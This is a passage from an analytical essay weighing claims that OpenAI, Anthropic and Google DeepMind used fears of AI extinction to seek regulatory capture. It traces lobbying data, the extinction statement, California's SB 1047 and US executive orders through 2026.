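The people named rejected the inference. Hiday said that RAND does not let funders influence its analysis and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz said that any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for frontier models impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and so give smaller companies an advantage. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would do the opposite, because only some companies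 could comply. Raji has the stronger argument about licenses. Levine is closer to the truth about the order's reporting duty, though the cost was very small.

The ties are close enough to justify suspicion, but there is no known request from a lab to RAND, and the people at RAND had reasons of their own. In April 2023, a month before Altman's testimony, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later explained that it was unfinished. People who believe that AI could kill millions have reason to want licenses without any prompting from a company. When Schreckinger asked whether this was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying, Bordelon himself said "I don't think it's an either/or", and added that even critics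 thought most of these people were true believers.

Bordelon also reported a different theory, that talk of catastrophe served to distract policymakers from privacy, bias and copyright, where rules could soon hurt the companies. This theory does not explain Biden's order well, because the order had whole sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy.

Politico's earlier story, from October, was mostly about Congress. Open Philanthropy had funded more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. One worked for Blumenthal and had come directly from OpenAI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or pursue particular policies. The fellowships are good evidence of access to the people writing AI bills, but none of the placements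 that Bordelon described was in the White House.

Buchanan's case is more closely connected to the order. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, recruited Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Senator Ted Cruz charged in 2024 that large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence policy "from the inside". Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is a serious problem for Cruz's charge, because shared views would explain the same hiring pattern without anyone having taken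 instructions.

### Who was doing the "massive corporate lobbying"?

LeCun's post of 29 October named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending, and the approximate totals for 2023 give a very different ranking.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2023 | Did LeCun name its AI chief? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19 million | No |
| Google | $14 million | Yes (Hassabis) |
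| Microsoft | $10 million | No |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | Yes (Amodei) |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | Yes (Altman) |

Meta, LeCun's employer, spent about 35 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By this measure, "massive" fits Google but is plainly wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lobbying totals have two major flaws. They cover every subject, and Meta and Google also faced antitrust, privacy and child safety issues, so the totals don't show how much was spent on AI. They also leave out much of what LeCun probably had in mind. An afternoon of Senate testimony by Altman costs almost nothing and may have more influence than a year of a lobbyist's work. A fairer version of the post would have said that the heads of these labs had unusual access, and that Meta had a much bigger lobbying operation to respond with.

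### Did fear of extinction move the White House?

The accusers said the labs influenced the order by spreading fear of extinction, which frightened officials into writing it. Allen's remark about the extinction statement's effect on Washington supports the claim that the labs spread this fear, but Ng's report that senior officials rolled their eyes at the subject counts against the claim that fear led officials to write the order.

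If Allen was right, the statement helped to put AI on the agenda. The heads of three labs had signed it, but so had Hinton, Bengio and many other academics, and a statement from the academics alone might have had much the same effect. This would support the charge only if the lab chiefs' signatures made the difference and the general alarm led to a clause that helped the labs.

If Ng was right, fear of extinction did not shape the order, but the labs could still have influenced it by raising other concerns, such as adversaries' use of open models. That concern threatens open source more directly than fear of extinction does.

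The two accounts may describe different people. Ng was talking about senior officials he had met, who may have been politely agreeing with a famous visitor. In Congress, the warnings alarmed some members. Bordelon reported that after hearing Alstott and others testify in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". That testimony emphasized biological threats, as does the order's definition of dangerous models. Most likely, the statement got officials to pay attention, but they based what they wrote on more familiar worries about national security.

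### What researchers of capture have found

Academic work on capture in AI policy mostly points to a different danger from the one Ng and LeCun described. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, about three months after Biden signed the order. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, but many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

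They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", which is consistent with what a training run at the order's threshold would cost.

The interviewees did think companies could steer the debate. They brought up agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Some cited the voluntary commitments, because a company's own promises can become the starting point for regulation. This is probably the most defensible form of the charge against the labs. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser's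 company, with LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

The study is limited as evidence about the order because its sample is small, its interviewees were giving opinions about a process mostly hidden from them too, and a RAND committee gave the study its ethics approval.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), are much more alarmed, and call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and the revolving door to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection and 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. The first period they studied, October 2023 to February 2024, includes the signing of the order, but the order is not one of the events they built the study around.

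Their count measures what journalists reported, and they state that it cannot show whether any mechanism caused a policy. The coding also required considerable judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 and had none in common for 35. The category is also broad enough to include breaking existing privacy or copyright law.

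The most common argument accompanying the mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Both are arguments for fewer rules, and in 2023 it was mostly critics of Biden's order who used them against it.

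## Whether the extinction warnings were a pretext

Nobody can know directly what Altman, Hassabis and Amodei believed in 2023. The claim that the labs spread fears they did not hold therefore has to rest on what their leaders stood to gain, what they had said before they had much to gain, and what they did once governments started writing rules.

### Who signed the extinction statement

Thompson made the most detailed argument based on commercial interests. In Stratechery, he counted the extinction statement's signatories by employer and compared each company's total with its market position.

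| Company | Signatories | Thompson's view of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 81 | Strong products, but slow to ship them, so caution suited it |
| OpenAI | 30 | In the lead |
| Anthropic | 15 | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
| Microsoft | 7 | Earning money from AI, but with models it did not control |
| Meta | 2, both junior | Giving its models away |
| Apple, Amazon | 0 | Waiting for the market to come to them |

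He found it striking how well the number and seniority of the signatories matched the companies' positions. But he says OpenAI's staff raised the alarm because their company was ahead, while Google's staff did so because theirs was slow. If both are reasons to sign, almost any tally would have fit the theory.

The raw totals also aren't adjusted for company size. About one in 2,200 of Google's more than 180,000 employees signed, compared with nearly one in ten of Anthropic's roughly 160. One would expect this difference if people who worried about AI went to work for a company founded by others with the same worry. Market position could also explain it, and the count can't distinguish between the two explanations.

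Thompson had a stronger point when he remarked that the signatories were not concerned enough to stop work. Signing required nothing of them. An earlier open letter in March 2023 had asked the labs to pause training for six months, and Altman criticized it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement he later signed was 22 words long and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not mention a pause.

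The usual defense is that a lab that stops alone only hands the lead to its rivals. The AI researcher David Krueger gave a version of it in testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He thought the chief executives were scared of what they were a few years from building and wanted something to "defuse the race", though he allowed that they might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. The defense is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, but it implies that the labs' leaders should ask for outside limits when they have the chance, which can be checked against their later conduct.

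### What the replies answer

Hassabis replied on 31 October 2023, two days after LeCun's post, and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he sorted the risks into near-term harms (such as deepfakes and bias), misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over AI as capable as people. He wanted to discuss loss of control early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

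The denial is weak evidence, since someone seeking capture would deny it too. The list does help answer critics such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, whom Business Insider quoted as saying that Big Tech was using a "quasi-religious ideology" to shore up its position. Whittaker and others thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, and Hassabis put present harms first. But the list doesn't address LeCun's fear that access would be restricted, because Hassabis described misuse as a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems".

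Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely, which shows that not everyone who warned of extinction was working for a company. His reply is not evidence about the motives of Altman, who still ran an AI company.

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, argued that the signatories had voiced these worries for years. Earlier statements support him. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in March he called for governments to regulate it. Neither had a large language model to protect from competitors at the time. The labs' leaders therefore did not invent the fear in 2023 as a lobbying tool, though they could still have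 used a sincere, long-held fear that way once it became profitable.

Altman is the hardest of the three to defend, because his emphasis changed as his circumstances did. Late in 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a long essay of September 2024 the only downside he spelled out was disruption to jobs. He may simply have changed his mind. Amodei's warnings have not faded in the same way. In January 2026 he wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up," according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

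Another reply is that if fear of extinction served the largest technology companies, their chief executives should have spread it, and most did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile. This is a good answer to the headlines that said Big Tech was lying about the risk, but a poor one to LeCun, because the three people he had named had all signed the statement.

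### The accusers' interests

Thompson's method applies equally to LeCun, who worked for Meta, and to Ng and Casado, who invest in startups. A rule requiring a license before release would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds AI from video. He told an audience at Davos that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone (Fortune, 2026). He now has a commercial reason to want investors to doubt the labs' large language models.

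Facebook reportedly did the opposite of what the charge alleges, playing down extinction risk with regulators in mind. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg, with LeCun present, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. The meeting took place nine years before LeCun accused others of exaggerating the risk.

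None of this makes LeCun or Ng wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, someone's assertion of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by a ratio. That ratio is how likely the person was to say it if it were true, divided by how likely they were to say it if it were false. A strong interest pushes the ratio toward one, because the person would say it either way. At one, the assertion neither raises nor lowers the odds. An interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, whether the speaker is a lab chief who warns of extinction or an investor who dismisses the warning.

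Hammond's defense also applies to the accusers. In 2015, about three years before he launched AI Fund, Ng was already comparing fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

### SB 1047 and the dispute with Sacks

How a lab acts when a rule could realistically pass is better evidence of its motives than what it says. If it used extinction warnings as a pretext for capture, it should back binding rules that burden its rivals and resist rules that mainly burden itself. A lab should accept some rules that burden it if its warnings were sincere.

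The first real test came in 2024 with California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and pay for outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Developers of open-weight models feared liability for what other people did with modified copies. As written, the bill was close to the law the labs supposedly wanted, because it was binding and especially awkward for Meta.

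OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, which put them on the same side as Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Ng and LeCun. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his company. Newsom vetoed it in September.

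This is strong evidence against a capture strategy by OpenAI and Google, though it does little to show that OpenAI was sincere. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, which fitted Altman's 2023 request to Congress for licensing, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he joined the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, in praising an order by President Trump that aimed to block state AI laws in favor of "a minimally burdensome national standard". Altman had asked for licenses while officials in Washington wanted rules, then opposed them once those in power no longer did. That can fairly be called opportunism, but a company trying to lock in regulation would not have given up so easily.

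Anthropic fits the accusation better, because it kept asking for rules. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose revenue floor exempts startups from its heaviest duties, and that startups were among its most important customers. Amodei had the stronger argument on startups, because the exemption is in the law. LeCun still told a worried senator in November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model, that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture".

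Political donations fit the same pattern as the bills. *The AI's Rulebook Is Up for Sale*, from the newsletter Synthetic Minds, reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz funded a rival political committee that was raising $125 million for candidates who favor lighter rules. In 2023, people at Andreessen Horowitz had been among those alleging regulatory capture, and OpenAI had been the main target of the charge.

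### Who stopped the 2026 order, and who signed up to it

The next federal rule responded to a danger that anyone could test. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. White House officials then drafted an order that would let developers voluntarily give the government access to such models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI favored it.

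Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March and had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan, phoned him that morning. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the planned ceremony. The White House called it off with about three hours to go, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

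The timing makes this more direct evidence of influence than anything known about the labs and Biden's order, and two of the callers ran large AI companies that wanted less regulation. It still isn't proof. The same source said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the government's access to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* judged it even lighter than the draft. The callers weren't responsible for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, because Frazier and Rozenshtein had already found it in the leaked draft. They also pointed out that the scheme could favor some companies less visibly, because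 officials help choose which trusted partners get a model early, and those left out may be less prepared for new attacks.

The new order uses no compute threshold. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The text mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order to security. Two of the accused labs supported the new order even without extinction warnings to justify it.

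Ng responded that week in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (Ng, 2026). He repeated that there had been intense lobbying "for regulatory capture or to suppress open source", and again dismissed human extinction as a science-fiction narrative that lobbyists had used. But he called the 2026 order "a close call" and "a reasonable compromise", thanked Sacks for helping to make it so, and accepted that the cyber risk was legitimate. He worried that lobbyists would be able to use a real danger more effectively than an imaginary one. He compared this to American states that require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money.

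The letter does not identify who did the lobbying, so it adds no evidence about who did what in 2023. But it does narrow the disagreement, because Biden's order had listed powerful automated cyberattacks among the abilities that made a model dangerous, and Ng now agreed that this danger was real. He still objected to compulsion, to rules out of proportion to the risk, and to the warnings about extinction.

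### Calls for testing in the summer of 2026

Eight days after Trump signed, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. He asked for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's summary of the essay, he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration grounds unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would again be accused of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

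Two days later the government did block models. According to The Next Web (2026), the White House put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Amazon's chief executive took security concerns to the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic could not practically sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the order disproportionate and, as The Next Web reported, argued that the same treatment could stop every frontier lab from releasing new models. The objection may suggest that Amodei liked regulation only until it applied to his company, though he had asked for tests with known standards and this ban was improvised. Either way, a government with the power to block models may well use it on the company that asked for the power.

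Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July. He proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. He told Axios that AI companies would pay for it and that he hoped it would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of entering the market. Altman wanted a U.S.-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to the best models as leverage.

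The three leading labs have all asked for certification that they can easily afford, as a theory of capture predicts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it, while startups and open-source developers "would face a much steeper climb". Hassabis's plan is the most open to the charge because the industry would pay its own examiner. But all three men aimed their proposals at the few most powerful models, and people who were truly frightened would have asked for much the same thing. The proposals fit both explanations, but they are still the accusers' best evidence since Altman's testimony because they would give someone the power to refuse approval, which Biden's order never did.

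The labs split more clearly over open weights. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. The State of AI noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google then signed, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

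Two of the three labs signed, which they would have had no reason to do if all three had wanted to eliminate open competition. However, they risked little by signing, and both had released smaller open models of their own. Anthropic had no open models to defend. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model.

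The request about distillation directly protects Anthropic's product, whatever it does for safety. Amodei's argument for testing open models is less self-serving. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to prepare, and he wanted to test whether this was true.

The next day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, asked for the kind of outside brake that Krueger's account implies. They wanted the government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and he wanted the decision to rest with government. OpenAI also backed the letter on open weights.

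*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an early copy of the list, includes 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Alarm was still concentrated at the leading labs, as Thompson would expect. But Meta had gone from two junior employees in Thompson's count to 62, including its chief scientist. In addition, 267 people had signed anonymously, which they would have had little need to do if they were carrying out their employer's lobbying strategy.

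In August, on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks again said Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture, and later said that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the frontier companies and favored smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models".

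It is uncertain how much room regulation would leave for open models. Nobody can recall published weights, so even an honest regulator would have reason to be stricter with open models than with closed ones. Anthropic would gain from that whether or not Amodei intended it.
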